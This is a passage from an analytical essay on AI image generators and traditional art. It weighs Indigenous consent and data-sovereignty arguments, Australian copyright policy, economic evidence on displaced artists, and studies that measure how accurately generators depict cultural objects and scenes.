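Critics can accept both histories and still deny that they are precedents for AI, because in both cases people inside the tradition directed the change. Javanese producers introduced the stamp, and Varma painted the goddesses himself. But software companies decide how to train generators, often without consulting any weaver or worshipper.

Defenders reply that insiders never fully controlled these traditions. Chinese middlemen supplied Javanese households with stamps, dyes and factory-made cloth, and Chinese businessmen owned the largest batik workshops. Varma depended on German machines and technicians. Control from within may not protect variety either, since an Indian painter's peacock displaced the swan.

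This reply works against the idea that outside equipment contaminates a tradition, but it works less well on the question of who chooses the pattern. A copper stamp prints whatever design its maker solders into it, while a generator comes with designs learned from other people's pictures. Fine-tuning gives back some of the choice, and other developers have tried it with ulos cloth motifs. But the participants in Beyond Bias noticed the limit, since they were still working on top of commercial models whose training data they could not see.

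Swiss mills copied Javanese batik patterns for profit, sometimes without understanding them, while Javanese workshops mechanised their own craft. An outsider who prompts a generator for "batik" is in roughly the same position as the mills. A batik maker who trains a model on her own designs is closer to the workshops, and the argument that change renews traditions is strongest in her case.

### More choice for each person

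The third claim comes from the economics of trade. In *Creative Destruction*, Cowen (2002) rejects the idea that globalisation will produce one bland world culture. He separates two kinds of diversity that people tend to confuse: how much one society differs from another, and how much choice people have within a society. When two societies exchange music, food and cloth, they become more alike, but people in both have more to choose from. Residents eat better than their grandparents did, even if a traveller is disappointed to find the same restaurants everywhere.

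Cowen also holds that contact between cultures creates new forms. Trinidad's steel bands make their instruments from oil drums, which the island had only because of a modern international industry. He argues that trade has also strengthened Indian hand-weaving and the popular music of Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Cowen wrote long before image generators, but his argument is easy to extend to them. Someone in Lima can ask a generator for a picture in the style of a Polish paper cut-out, and a Polish artist can try combining that style with Andean weaving.

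A book review, *Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), calls the argument attractive but only half convincing, because Cowen never defines globalisation or cultural diversity precisely. Suppose that two islands have five styles of weaving each and none in common. After contact, four styles die out and the remaining six are available on both islands. Each islander can now choose from six styles instead of five, but the world has six instead of ten, so whether diversity has risen or fallen depends on which number the definition uses.

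This is the main objection to the third claim. One answer is that the number of styles is not fixed, because mixing produces new styles that may outnumber those lost. Another is that a style hardly anyone could see added little to most people's lives. Cowen accepts that contact can damage a small society's ethos, the shared outlook and confidence from which its art comes. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends partly on whether one thinks a style matters only for the people who enjoy it. Someone who values a style as the inheritance of a particular community will not accept new hybrids as compensation for losing it.

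Trade can keep hand-weaving alive because foreign customers pay weavers for their cloth. A generated picture of handwoven cloth earns the weaver nothing unless it leads someone to buy the real thing. This difference weakens the comparison between generators and trade. The wider choice is also partly theoretical. A model may be able to imitate hundreds of styles, but a user who asks for "a folk art pattern" will tend to get a typical one, and someone who has never heard of Łowicz cut-outs won't ask for them.

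## The view that tradition-holders should control the use

The third group in this dispute holds that tradition-holders should decide whether a company may train a model on their designs, what users may make with it and who receives the money. On this view, even a flawless picture can wrong them if nobody asked their permission.

### Why a better imitation can be worse

Some designs are off limits even to most members of the culture they come from. Arts Law's *The problem with AI generated images*, a comment from a legal service for Australian artists, explains that traditional Aboriginal body markings are unique to each language group and hold sacred knowledge. Strict rules govern each design and its use, so an Aboriginal person can't simply make one up.

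Generated pictures tend to break these rules clumsily. Guenzler (2025), in *Adobe slammed for use of AI-Generated images of Indigenous people and artworks*, reported that Adobe Stock, a website that sells ready-made pictures to businesses, offered pictures labelled as Indigenous Australians with random markings that had no clan significance. Such markings are insulting because they treat the designs as decoration, though they don't reveal any secrets. A model that got the markings right would satisfy someone who objects only to distortion, but it would also give anyone who typed a request a design that belongs to a particular group.

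In 1971 Aboriginal men at Papunya, a government settlement in central Australia, began to paint ceremonial designs on boards in modern paints. Other Aboriginal people objected that some boards showed things only initiated men should see, and the painters started to leave out or cover the restricted parts. Art historians often give this as one reason for the spread of the dotted surfaces that buyers now consider typical of Aboriginal art. A model trained on photographs of the early boards could reproduce the restricted designs without its users knowing.

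Other designs are public but belong to someone. A clan may hold the right to paint a particular story, and an outsider who paints it without asking has done wrong even if the picture is beautiful. Garlett, a columnist for the Australian news site The Nightly, says cultural sovereignty is at stake, "the right to control and protect our own cultural heritage". In *How AI is creating a new form of tech colonialism*, Stasiuk and McMullan object to "First Nations art" that no First Nations person helped make.

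People can hold these objections and still welcome AI in other fields. For *Nuu-chah-nulth artists speak out against AI-generated art and fashion models*, O’Malley (2026) interviewed Koyah Morgan-Banke, a young designer and neuroscience student from the Toquaht and Secwépemc First Nations in Canada. Morgan-Banke finds AI exciting in science, where it makes data analysis much easier, but "horrifying" in creative work.

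Another argument is about money and applies to designs that are neither secret nor owned. A community spends generations developing a style, a company trains on pictures of it, and the income goes to the company and to whoever sells the output. Here too, a better imitation does more damage because more buyers will accept it in place of the original.

### The CARE principles

Outsiders were collecting Indigenous culture as data long before AI. *Scraped Without Asking*, by the blogger rawveg, begins with the anthropologist Jesse Walter Fewkes, who set out with a wax-cylinder phonograph in March 1890 and recorded songs and stories of the Passamaquoddy people of Maine. The cylinders went into museum collections, where outsiders decided who could listen to them.

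The CARE principles are an answer to such histories. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and organisations, published them in 2019 as a companion to the FAIR principles, under which scientists try to make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR is about making data easy to share, whereas CARE is about the terms on which people share it. "Data" here includes songs, stories and designs as well as statistics. The four letters stand for:

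- **Collective benefit.** The community as a whole should gain from the use of its data.
- **Authority to control.** Indigenous peoples have the right to govern such data, which includes deciding who gets access.
- **Responsibility.** Those who use the data should be able to show how they support the people it came from, for example by building up skills and languages.
- **Ethics.** Users should weigh harms and benefits from the people's own standpoint and over the whole life of the data, including uses that nobody has yet thought of.

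Suppose a developer wants to train an image generator on photographs of a clan's bark paintings. Under this view, the developer would have to ask whoever makes such decisions for the clan, even if the photographs were already on the web. The decision-makers might exclude some paintings, allow a model for the local school and refuse to let anyone sell its output. Payment would go to something the clan shares. The agreement would also have to cover later models, since developers often build a new model on an old one. A licence from the photographer might satisfy copyright law, but it would meet none of these conditions.

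The principles are not law, so organisations can choose whether to follow them. In *Wikimedia and GLAMs*, Janke (2026) describes a related guide to Indigenous data sovereignty, which her law firm worked on with Wikimedia Australia. Such ideas fit awkwardly with Wikimedia because its projects, including Wikipedia, depend on licences that let anyone reuse the material. The Passamaquoddy have worked with the Library of Congress to label the old recordings with the tribe's own conditions. Programs that collect training data can ignore these conditions, even if considerate visitors respect them.

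### What copyright leaves out

Copyright protects a particular work by an identifiable author for a limited time, and many traditional designs fail all three conditions.

Australia's Federal Court considered the difficulty over authorship in 1998. A textile company had copied a painting of a waterhole by John Bulun Bulun, a Ganalbingu artist from Arnhem Land, and he had a good claim as its author. But the waterhole was sacred to the Ganalbingu people, whose customary law governed how he could depict it, so they also claimed an interest in the copyright. The court refused to make them owners, but found that Bulun Bulun owed his people a duty to protect the design, which gave them some protection through him. They would have had much less if the company had taken the subject from an old rock painting instead of a living artist's work.

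Age is a simpler obstacle, because Australian copyright generally ends 70 years after the author's death and ancestral designs are often far older than that. Few people mind that Wang Mian's plum branch has been free to copy for centuries, but the same rule applies to designs that a community still regards as its own.

Copyright also doesn't cover style. A painter who fills a new composition with dots doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, and a generated picture that resembles thousands of paintings without closely copying one usually doesn't either. Training raises a separate copyright question because developers copy whole images to do it. Much of the legal dispute over AI therefore concerns training, but even a ruling against developers would benefit only copyright holders.

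International law has not filled the gap. Since 2001, member states of the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, have been discussing protection for "traditional cultural expressions" such as designs, songs and stories. The treaty they adopted in May 2024 covers patents based on genetic resources and associated traditional knowledge, but not cultural expressions. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI encourages states to use AI to preserve heritage, including Indigenous knowledge, but it is not legally binding.

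Some countries regulate labels instead. In the United States, a 1990 law forbids sellers from passing off other goods as Native American work. This protects buyers from deception and makers from one kind of unfair competition. But the law doesn't forbid honestly labeled copies, so it doesn't help someone who believes that nobody should have copied the design at all.

### Fake Aboriginal art before and after generators

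Aboriginal art is the best-documented case, partly because the Australian government studied imitations just before image generators became popular. In *Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander visual arts and crafts* (2022), the Productivity Commission, the government's independent research and advisory body, put total sales at A$250 million or more in 2019–20. That included about $35 million in artworks sold through art centres, which are mostly community-owned, and at least $80 million in merchandise and consumer products.

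Imitation was already normal at the cheap end of the market. In its summary, *Protecting Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander visual arts and crafts*, the Productivity Commission states that two in three Indigenous-style souvenirs were fake, with no connection to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people. Torre (2022), in *Call for action as new report reveals two thirds of "Indigenous" souvenirs*, applies this share to the entire quarter-billion-dollar market, but the figure covers only souvenirs. Buyers spent up to $54 million that year on products by non-Indigenous makers, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Artist Warns AI Could Undermine First Nations Artists’ Control* (2026). The federal Office for the Arts reports that about 60% of international visitors buy inauthentic art, which fits the idea that imitations sell best to buyers with little connection to the tradition.

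Stock-image sites had the same problem. In March 2022, AkaneNintendo (2022) complained on Adobe's forum about a contributor, apparently based in India, who was selling "Aboriginal art" (*Blatant cultural appropriation / art theft of Aboriginal artwork*). The most popular image generators were not yet open to the public. The technology site ChannelNews later found roughly 8,000 works by the same contributor. It also counted 358,852 results for "aboriginal art" on Adobe Stock, but that figure includes genuine work, human imitations and AI images.

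Generators then made imitation almost free. The news site Crikey found dozens of Indigenous-style images on Adobe Stock and Shutterstock that the sites had marked as AI-generated, despite policies meant to protect Indigenous culture. By May 2025, almost half of all pictures on Adobe Stock were AI-generated. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025), which takes the figure from a photographer's blog, puts the number at more than 300 million in three years, as many as photographers had uploaded in 20 years.

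AAP FactCheck's *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* examined a fake that wasn't for sale, a picture shared by several history pages on Facebook. It showed people beneath a rock painting about six metres high, which the caption attributed to the Wandjina tradition of the Kimberley region and dated to thousands of years ago. Experts and a local artist said that it didn't resemble any art from the area. The National Indigenous Times' *AI-generated Aboriginal art fakes 'disrespectful and upsetting'* explains that Wandjina is a creation spirit associated with rain and sacred to three peoples of the region. A more accurate picture would be unlikely to resolve their complaint.

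Nobody knows how much AI has added to the trade in fakes. According to EconoTimes, The Guardian reported in November 2026 that searches of Temu, Shein and Amazon turned up products described as Aboriginal paintings, most with no artist's name. The newspaper did not identify any listing as AI-made. The Productivity Commission's figures predate AI generators and could serve as a baseline, but nobody seems to have repeated the count.

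### What Australia has done since

The Commission urged the government to pass a law that would let Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities protect their cultures from misappropriation, and in January 2023 the government promised one. The law would protect what Australians call Indigenous Cultural and Intellectual Property (ICIP), which covers knowledge, stories and symbols as well as art. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that Australian law still didn't recognise ICIP as a right, though existing rights such as copyright cover parts of it.

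Political attention went to AI training instead. In November 2024 a Senate committee warned that AI tools were harvesting culturally sensitive material without consent, according to IF Magazine. The Australian Government (2026) published its response in April. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission itself had raised the possibility of a copyright exception for data mining, which would have let developers train on works without permission. Arts Law said the proposal "gravely undermines" First Nations cultural and intellectual property, according to ArtsHub's *First Nations intellectual property vs AI*. The government ruled out the exception.

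Another disputed proposal would let companies use works unless the creator opts out. The Conversation's *An opt‑out system for AI companies to access creative works doesn’t gel* (2026) objects that this forces creators to act to protect rights they already have. Opting out would be even harder for a community with thousands of designs that appear in other people's photographs.

In July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no company should train AI on Australian art "without the artist's control", according to AdNews' *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026). Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes a parliamentary committee's final report, published in November with more than 40 recommendations. The committee backed a new way to compensate artists when AI is trained on their work, but the music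 industry opposed any change, according to Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026). In *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* (2026), the music rights body APRA AMCOS nevertheless welcomed the committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

Licences and compensation would help a living Aboriginal painter whose pictures are in a training set, but would do little for a clan whose designs are too old for copyright, because the clan would have nothing to license. "The artist's control" also differs from a community's control, since an artist could agree to a use that the community's rules forbid. Australia could therefore settle its dispute over AI and copyright without meeting the main demand of people who hold this third view.

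### Do cheap imitations take income from makers?

The economic argument assumes that buyers accept generated images in place of human work. The most direct evidence comes from a large stock-image marketplace that began to admit labelled AI images in December 2022. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, treat each search keyword as a separate market. For legal reasons the site kept AI images out of markets involving brand names, so these served as a comparison group:

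effect = (change where the site admitted AI images) − (change where it banned them)

The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general fall in advertising. In the newest estimates, from Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026), total sales rose by 82%, but sales of images made without AI fell by 28%, and the number of active artists working without AI fell by 29%.

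Whether small markets suffer more matters for heritage art, but the 2025 version of the study is confusing on this point. According to its introduction, production in niche markets shifts almost completely to AI. Yet its detailed estimates imply that output made without AI fell by roughly 13% in smaller markets and 25% in larger ones, while sales fell by about 23% and 38%. Both findings could be true if so many AI images entered the small markets that human work became a smaller share of the total, even though less of it disappeared. Each remaining human-made image in a small market did face a larger drop in its chance of selling.

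*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) supports the same conclusion with data from Pixiv, a Japanese website for anime and manga art. NovelAI released a generator suited to that style in October 2022. By November, AI accounted for about 22% of new illustrations on the site but only 4% of comics, because comics need characters who look the same from panel to panel. Illustrators who did not use AI cut their uploads by 10.1% relative to comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among creators who linked to commercial pages, such as paid subscriptions.

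Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks, and uploads fell most for the fictional worlds that AI users copied most. If heritage art works the same way, a widely imitated style such as dot painting is more at risk of these declines than one that few outsiders know. But Kim and colleagues measured uploads and attention, and bookmarks are only an indirect sign of what an artist earns.

Neither result applies directly to handmade objects. A business that licenses a picture for a web page needs only the picture, whereas someone who buys a bark painting usually wants that particular object and cares who made it, which should protect makers of expensive work. But the stock site labelled AI images clearly and prevented undercutting by charging the same price for every image, and a souvenir stall does neither. The stock-image evidence probably applies best to the income artists earn by licensing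 designs for mugs, fabrics and brochures, and next best to cheap souvenirs, where most buyers were already getting fakes. AI generators may take some souvenir sales from existing counterfeiters instead of from artists.

Makers are already trying to use the difference to their advantage. Fairley (2026), in *The 'handmade' label is no longer enough*, describes creators who rely on the word "handmade" to attract buyers and argues that they also need to tell another story about their work. Makridis (2026), an economist who studies artists' work and pay, reasons that if audiences value human work, credible proof of origin becomes economically important. Such proof would raise the value of genuine heritage art, but only if buyers trusted it.

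In an Australian survey in July 2025, more than 80% of over 890 visual artists thought that AI threatened their income, practice and moral rights, according to EconoTimes. In Britain, 26% of illustrators said by early 2024 that they had lost work to AI, according to CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, citing the Society of Authors. Both figures come from artists' own reports, and neither survey is about heritage makers.

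No study appears to have measured how generators have affected the income of people who make traditional art by hand. The stock-image and Pixiv results make a loss plausible where buyers want only the look of a tradition, but they don't measure it for weaving, carving or bark painting. The argument from consent doesn't depend on lost income, since a clan could object to the use of a sacred design even if its painters' sales rose.

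### Who speaks for a community?

A developer can get permission only if somebody is entitled to give it. Some traditions have clear custodians. In Aboriginal art, for example, people can often say which clan holds which story. Chinese ink painting has no comparable owner. Its practitioners live in many countries, and Dong Qichang and his rivals could not even agree on who counted as a proper painter. A government might claim to speak for all practitioners, but it could then license a minority's designs without that minority's consent.

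Members of one community may also disagree about what is appropriate. The Bulun Bulun case partly answers this objection, because the court recognised a duty to a people without first settling every question about its internal affairs. Communities also already decide what is appropriate when a museum asks to exhibit an object. A sensible rule might require consent for sacred or clan-owned designs, and only credit, or nothing, where a style has spread far beyond any one group. This would protect less than some advocates want, but it would cover the cases where their argument is strongest.

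### Would control freeze a tradition?

Defenders of AI generators can point out that much of what people now value began as unauthorised borrowing. Swiss mills copied Javanese batik without permission, and their work influenced West African wax prints. A strict system of consent would have prevented some of this borrowing, along with the harm it caused. Custodians could also use their authority against young artists in their own communities, who may want to try mixtures that elders dislike.

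But a community can control how its tradition is used without banning change. At Papunya, objections to the early boards pushed painters towards new ways of composing a picture, which contributed to one of the most successful new styles of the twentieth century. Tradition-holders may also choose to use generators themselves. The research project *AIAI*, on AI, art and Indigeneity, let curious artists experiment with the tools even though its organisers expected biased results, and used the artists' responses to think through the design of a better model. Control could freeze a tradition where one authority decides every use, but the risk is much smaller where the rules cover only sacred designs and outsiders' commercial use.

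### Enforcement and open models

An open model is one whose developer has released the numbers produced by its training, so anyone can download it and run it at home. Once thousands of copies exist, no clan or court can recall them, and a user can train a copy further on a few dozen pictures without telling anyone. A law requiring consent for training would bind large companies with something to lose, but it would come too late for models already released.

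Even a maker with ordinary copyright can struggle to protect their work. The News International's *How AI scraping left this designer's entire catalogue copied* (2026) reports that Warwick Levy, a Sydney designer who makes T-shirts with local artists, found thousands of copies of his work on the shopping site Temu. He blames AI scraping, the automated collection of material from websites. A remote art centre with a small staff and no copyright in the oldest designs would be in a weaker position.

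It is easier to police the sale of AI images than their creation. The marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied kept AI images out of markets involving brand names to avoid legal trouble, and it required labels on the rest. So a large platform can exclude a category of generated images when it has a legal reason to. Platforms currently have much less legal reason to exclude sacred designs than trademarks. A right that communities could enforce against sellers wouldn't stop someone from generating a Wandjina figure in private or posting it on Facebook for free, but it could remove much of the profit from making such images.

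## How accurately generators depict traditions

People can check how often generated pictures get a tradition wrong only if someone decides what counts as wrong. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) left much of that decision to people who know the objects from their own lives.

### Rubrics from people who know the objects

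Between December 2024 and April 2025 the researchers held online workshops with 27 people. Some were current or former residents of Kerala or Tamil Nadu, two states in southern India, and the rest were blind or partially sighted people in the UK. The research team, which included members of all three communities, picked two objects for each:

- **Kerala:** the Kasavu saree, an off-white garment with a gold border, and the Chundan Vallam, a long snake boat that crews race at festivals.
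- **Tamil Nadu:** the mridangam, a barrel-shaped drum used in South Indian classical music, and the pallanguzhi, a board game in which players collect shells or seeds from rows of pits.
- **Blind people in the UK:** the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading braille.

Participants judged whether each of a set of generated pictures and photographs could represent the object to the public, then listed what a good picture has to show. The researchers described the pictures aloud to blind participants. In every group, participants said that the object had to look as if it would work and that nobody should be able to mistake it for something else. On the second point, one participant said, "if it's not white with a gold border, then it's just a saree".

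The researchers turned these answers into a rubric of five to ten yes-or-no criteria for each object. They had five generators, released between 2023 and 2025, each make ten pictures of every object, for a total of 300. The researcher who had led the relevant workshops marked each picture, and a picture passed only if it met every criterion. The pass rate was 40% for the guide cane, 18% for the pallanguzhi, 12% for the saree, 10% for the mridangam, 8% for the braille notetaker and zero for the snake boat.

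Four of the five generators left out the black disc in the middle of the mridangam's head in every picture. The disc is slightly raised from the skin, and the drum needs it for its tone. Many pictures also lacked the leather straps along the body, which keep the heads tight and let players tune the drum. In 70% of the pictures, the drum looked too much like some other percussion instrument. Someone who has never seen a mridangam might not notice these errors, but a player would see that the drum couldn't make the right sound.

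The two British objects are useful for comparison because neither is a traditional art form. The braille notetaker did no better than the mridangam, although it is a modern device used in a rich, English-speaking country. This suggests a generator can fail because an object is unfamiliar to most people, not only because it comes from a culture far from the developers' own.

### What an all-or-nothing score hides

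Requiring a picture to meet every criterion produces low scores even when most details are right. If a picture has the same chance *p* of meeting each of *k* criteria, and the criteria are independent, then

chance of passing = *p*^*k*

If a picture had a 90% chance of meeting each of ten criteria, only about 35% of pictures would meet them all. An object with more criteria is therefore harder to get right, and the snake boat had ten while the saree had five.

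Errors in generated pictures aren't independent, so a single pass rate can hide large differences in accuracy. In Johnson and colleagues' results, the saree and the mridangam, a drum, have almost the same pass rate, but the average saree picture met 59% of its criteria and the average drum picture only 27%. Most sarees had the right colours and border (86%) and no heavy embellishment (88%). They usually failed because the cloth didn't look like crisp cotton throughout or because the picture didn't clearly show the pleats and drape. Most of the drums were wrong in nearly every respect. A textile seller might be able to use many of the failed saree pictures, but a music teacher would have to throw out most of the drum pictures.

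The boat's score of zero is also partly due to one criterion, which required the stern to be a straight, pointed tip angled slightly upward. Only one picture in 50 met it, so the boat could not have scored above 2% even if every picture had met all the other criteria. The average boat picture met 68% of the criteria, but that figure is inflated because six of the ten counted as met whenever a picture had no oarsmen. The stern criterion may also be wrong. Descriptions of snake boats usually say that the stern towers up like a cobra's hood and the bow is long, low and tapered. The researcher who marked the pictures had led the creation of the rubric and presumably knew which end was meant, but another marker could easily have been misled.

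Strict scoring is still defensible. The blind participants themselves gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether the public should see a picture, although the Indian groups could also say that one needed improvement. Rubric scores matched the majority verdict on more than 80% of the workshop pictures, but this test favours the rubrics because the researchers built them from the same judgements. How strict the scoring should be depends on how the picture will be used. One wrong feature can spoil a picture in a textbook on musical instruments, while a concert poster may need only a drum that listeners recognise.

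### Missing things that nobody asked for

Traditions also include festivals, greetings and family occasions, and a picture of one may be wrong because it leaves something out. Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested such scenes in *CULTURALFRAMES* with 983 prompts about ten countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the prompts from an educational guide to each country's customs, and people who knew the country removed unsuitable ones. Four generators then made 3,637 pictures: Flux.1 dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and Imagen 3, all from 2024, and OpenAI's GPT-Image, from 2025. Three paid raters who had grown up in the relevant country judged each picture.

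The raters considered both explicit expectations, which come from the words of the prompt, and implicit ones, which come from knowing the culture. A prompt for a bride and groom exchanging vows at a Hindu wedding explicitly requires a couple, but someone who knows such weddings will also look for a priest and a sacred fire. Raters gave 0 for no match, 0.5 for a partial match and 1 for a complete one.

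The raters gave less than full marks 44% of the time. Like the rubrics, this figure counts a nearly right picture as a miss. The researchers report that 68% of these lower ratings concerned a picture that got something in the prompt wrong, and 49% one that lacked something the culture implied. The two shares overlap because some pictures failed in both ways. As shares of all ratings, they are about 30% and 22%.

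The most common complaint was about explicit errors, where the generator hadn't drawn what the user requested. Some of these were ordinary failures to follow instructions, which could happen with any prompt. But raters often marked nationality words such as "Iranian" and "Brazilian" as badly depicted, so some explicit errors were cultural too. About two-thirds of comments from raters in Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil were about explicit errors, compared with only about a third in Japan and Iran, where most comments were about missing rituals, clothes or settings. This could mean that the generators are worse at depicting Japanese and Iranian customs, or that raters there pay more attention to them.

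Imagen 3's safety filter blocked 290 prompts, almost 30% of the total, mainly because its developer restricted pictures of children. This restriction makes many family ceremonies impossible to depict. Raters never saw the blocked scenes, so an accuracy score that covers only finished pictures does not account for them.

Older tests often focused on single items. According to a comparison by Nayak and colleagues, the CUBE benchmark tested two generators with 1,000 prompts about concepts from eight countries, such as dishes and landmarks. Its raters judged only explicit expectations, meaning those stated in the prompt. They could check whether a picture showed the right dish, but they would not catch a missing priest at a wedding if the prompt didn't mention one.

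### Unknown names and convincing substitutes

Generators can also fail because they don't recognise an item's name. *CuRe* (Rege, Nie and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 300 foods, clothes, buildings and other items from 64 countries, varying how much the prompt revealed about each one. When the prompt gave only the name "banku", a kind of dumpling from Ghana, the generator drew a bank. When the researchers added "Ghana", it drew a man. It drew food only when they also described banku as a dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater thought the result looked like a generic dumpling that didn't reflect the country's cooking.

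The last of the three pictures, the generic dumpling, is the most troublesome. Anyone who wants banku will reject a picture of a bank, but someone who has never eaten banku may accept the dumpling. Extra description can therefore turn an obvious error into a plausible one. It doesn't always make the picture plausible, though. DALL-E 3, from 2023, drew convincing Indian oil lamps from a two-word prompt, but when the researchers asked for a jebena, an Ethiopian coffee pot, and named the country, the results didn't look like pottery.

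Iványi-Bitter, Bacsi and Szakács, writing in Disegno, use the term "epistemic cultural flattening" for plausible failures, where a picture looks coherent and well made but lacks the details an informed viewer would need to identify its culture. They list six forms. In "generic-European substitution", for example, a request for a Hungarian street produces a postcard view that could be almost anywhere in the region. In "ornamental drift", the decoration looks like folk embroidery but doesn't follow the rules of any particular tradition.

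In one study, raters familiar with each culture scored about 900 AI-generated pictures of architecture, fine art and folk art from 1 to 7, rating technical quality separately from cultural fit. The pictures came from four generators from 2023 and 2024 (Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, and Flux Schnell). The 87 Hungarian pictures averaged 4.22 for technical quality and 1.92 for cultural fit. Across the eight cultures with complete results, pictures of cultures less well represented online scored lower on technical quality, cultural fit and a third measure, stylistic accuracy. The difference was largest for stylistic accuracy.

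The gap of 2.3 points supports the idea that polished output can be inaccurate, but the article's figures are inconsistent. It gives an overall average of 1.92 for cultural fit in the Hungarian set, while the four generators' individual averages range from 2.49 to 2.78. An overall average can't be lower than all the averages that make it up, so at least one set of numbers must be wrong or based on different data.

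The prompts were demanding too. One asked for Gyula Benczúr's 1896 painting of the recapture of Buda Castle. Only a close copy could fully satisfy a rater who knew the painting, so a low score mostly shows that the generator had not memorised it. A generator that could reproduce the painting might still have learned very little about Hungarian art. Another prompt asked for the folk costume "of Kalotaszeg" from Hungary, although Kalotaszeg, a historically Hungarian region, is now in Romania. Its costume belongs to a Hungarian tradition, but the example shows that countries are an awkward proxy for cultures, as the researchers acknowledge.

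Historical clothing shows a similar pattern. In *Digital Heritage and Fashion*, published in 2026, Al-Ghamdi and Yusuf compared 15 real garments, ten of them non-Western, with versions generated by Gemini and ChatGPT-4o. Meixueiro Aguilar's *Fashion, Cultural Heritage and the Upbringing of AI*, a summary of their work, reports that both systems captured recognisable symbols and silhouettes but often got motifs and important design elements wrong. The researchers wrote detailed prompts, so vague requests don't explain these errors. The summary gives no scores, so it doesn't show how large the errors were or whether the systems depicted the Western garments more accurately.

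### When people who know the culture disagree

All these results depend on human judgement, and the judges often disagree. Participants in the workshops that Johnson and colleagues held disagreed about 33% of the pictures. They could not agree, for instance, on whether a guide cane with red reflective tape was a suitable representation. The researchers left contested features out of the rubrics. That makes the rubrics easier to defend, but it may also favour the majority's idea of an object over a minority's, which is a fault critics also find in generators.

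Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. A common rule of thumb requires at least 0.67 for firm conclusions. The raters in *CULTURALFRAMES* reached 0.32 on whether a picture matched its prompt, and those who assessed the Hungarian set and its comparison cultures reached 0.20 to 0.29.

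Even with such low values, a large gap between two generators can still be real, because random differences between raters partly cancel out over thousands of pictures. But the score of any single picture means little, and so do small differences between countries, especially if each country has its own few raters. If the Hungarian raters were stricter than the French ones, for example, the two countries' scores could differ even if the generators depicted both equally well.

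The community evaluation in *Back to the Communities* looks at these disagreements more closely. It involved 59 people from 19 countries, but only eight national groups rated pictures. Each group consisted of a member of the research team and two or three others from the same culture. The groups wrote down what they expected, rated pictures that Gemini had made in 2025 and then discussed them. The 312 pictures covered themes such as breakfasts, birthday parties and people in a particular city.

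The groups found stereotypes in nearly 75% of the pictures and considered about half of those demeaning. Ugandans called 60% of their pictures demeaning, partly because the generator drew rural poverty even when they asked for Kampala, the capital. Nigerians called only 3% of theirs demeaning. The Swiss found stereotypes in every picture but thought none of them demeaning, because Switzerland promotes the same idealised image to tourists.

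People in the same group also noticed different things. A Swiss German noticed that some "Swiss" pictures showed Bavarian lederhosen, which the French-speaking Swiss in the group missed. Two Nigerian men were satisfied with a picture that a Nigerian woman found demeaning, and she was the only one of the three still living in Nigeria. Average agreement was slightly below zero in the Nigerian group and 0.53 in the Pakistani group, whose members were all women of a similar age. A researcher could therefore raise agreement by choosing similar raters, but would learn less about the community.

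The proportion of stereotypes was far lower in *CULTURALFRAMES*, where it ranged from 10% to 16% depending on the generator. The difference probably has several causes. The community groups used prompts such as "a birthday party in" a named country, which tend to make generators fill the scene with national symbols. Irish raters, for example, got birthday parties with the leprechaun hats and shamrocks of St Patrick's Day. The groups also saw three pictures for each prompt and discussed them, whereas the online raters saw one picture per generator. Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that stereotypes are hard to identify from a single picture. The rate of stereotyping also depends on the kind of request, so neither figure applies to all requests.

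The main studies differ in other ways that matter when comparing their numbers. The table lists only the generators whose pictures people rated.

| Study | Generators, with year of release | Who judged the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | DALL-E 3 (2023); Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux.1 dev (2024); GPT Image-1 (2025) | The researcher who had led the workshops on the object |
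| Nayak and colleagues | Flux.1 dev, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Imagen 3 (2024); GPT-Image (2025) | Three online raters from the country |
| Rege and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022); Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, Flux.1 dev (2024) | Three online raters from the country |
| Disegno | Stable Diffusion XL (2023); Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, Flux Schnell (2024) | About three informed raters per culture |
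| *Back to the Communities* | Gemini, as available in 2025 | A researcher and two or three others from the culture |

### Software as the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers would like software to do the job. Johnson and colleagues gave their rubrics to OpenAI's GPT-4o and had it mark the same 300 images. It was too lenient on five of the six objects, all but the pallanguzhi. For example, it passed 21% of the mridangams, compared with the human marker's 10%, and 17% of the snake boats, when the human had passed none.

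GPT-4o's verdicts agreed with the human ones on between 78% and 88% of pictures, depending on the object. But so many pictures failed that rejecting every one without looking would have agreed with the human at least as often as GPT-4o did on every object except the guide cane. It would have agreed on 90% of the mridangams and 100% of the boats.

GPT-4o was nearly always right about whether a cane was white, but it did badly on shape, arrangement and material, such as whether dots formed valid braille (39% agreement) or what covered the head of a drum (46%). Some of these are hard for anyone to judge from a picture, but participants considered many of them essential. A second human marker, who had not met the communities, had trouble too. The written rubric had lost some of what people said in the workshops, so this marker took "no heavy embellishments" on a saree to mean no embellishment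 at all, while the participants had been happy with a patterned gold border.

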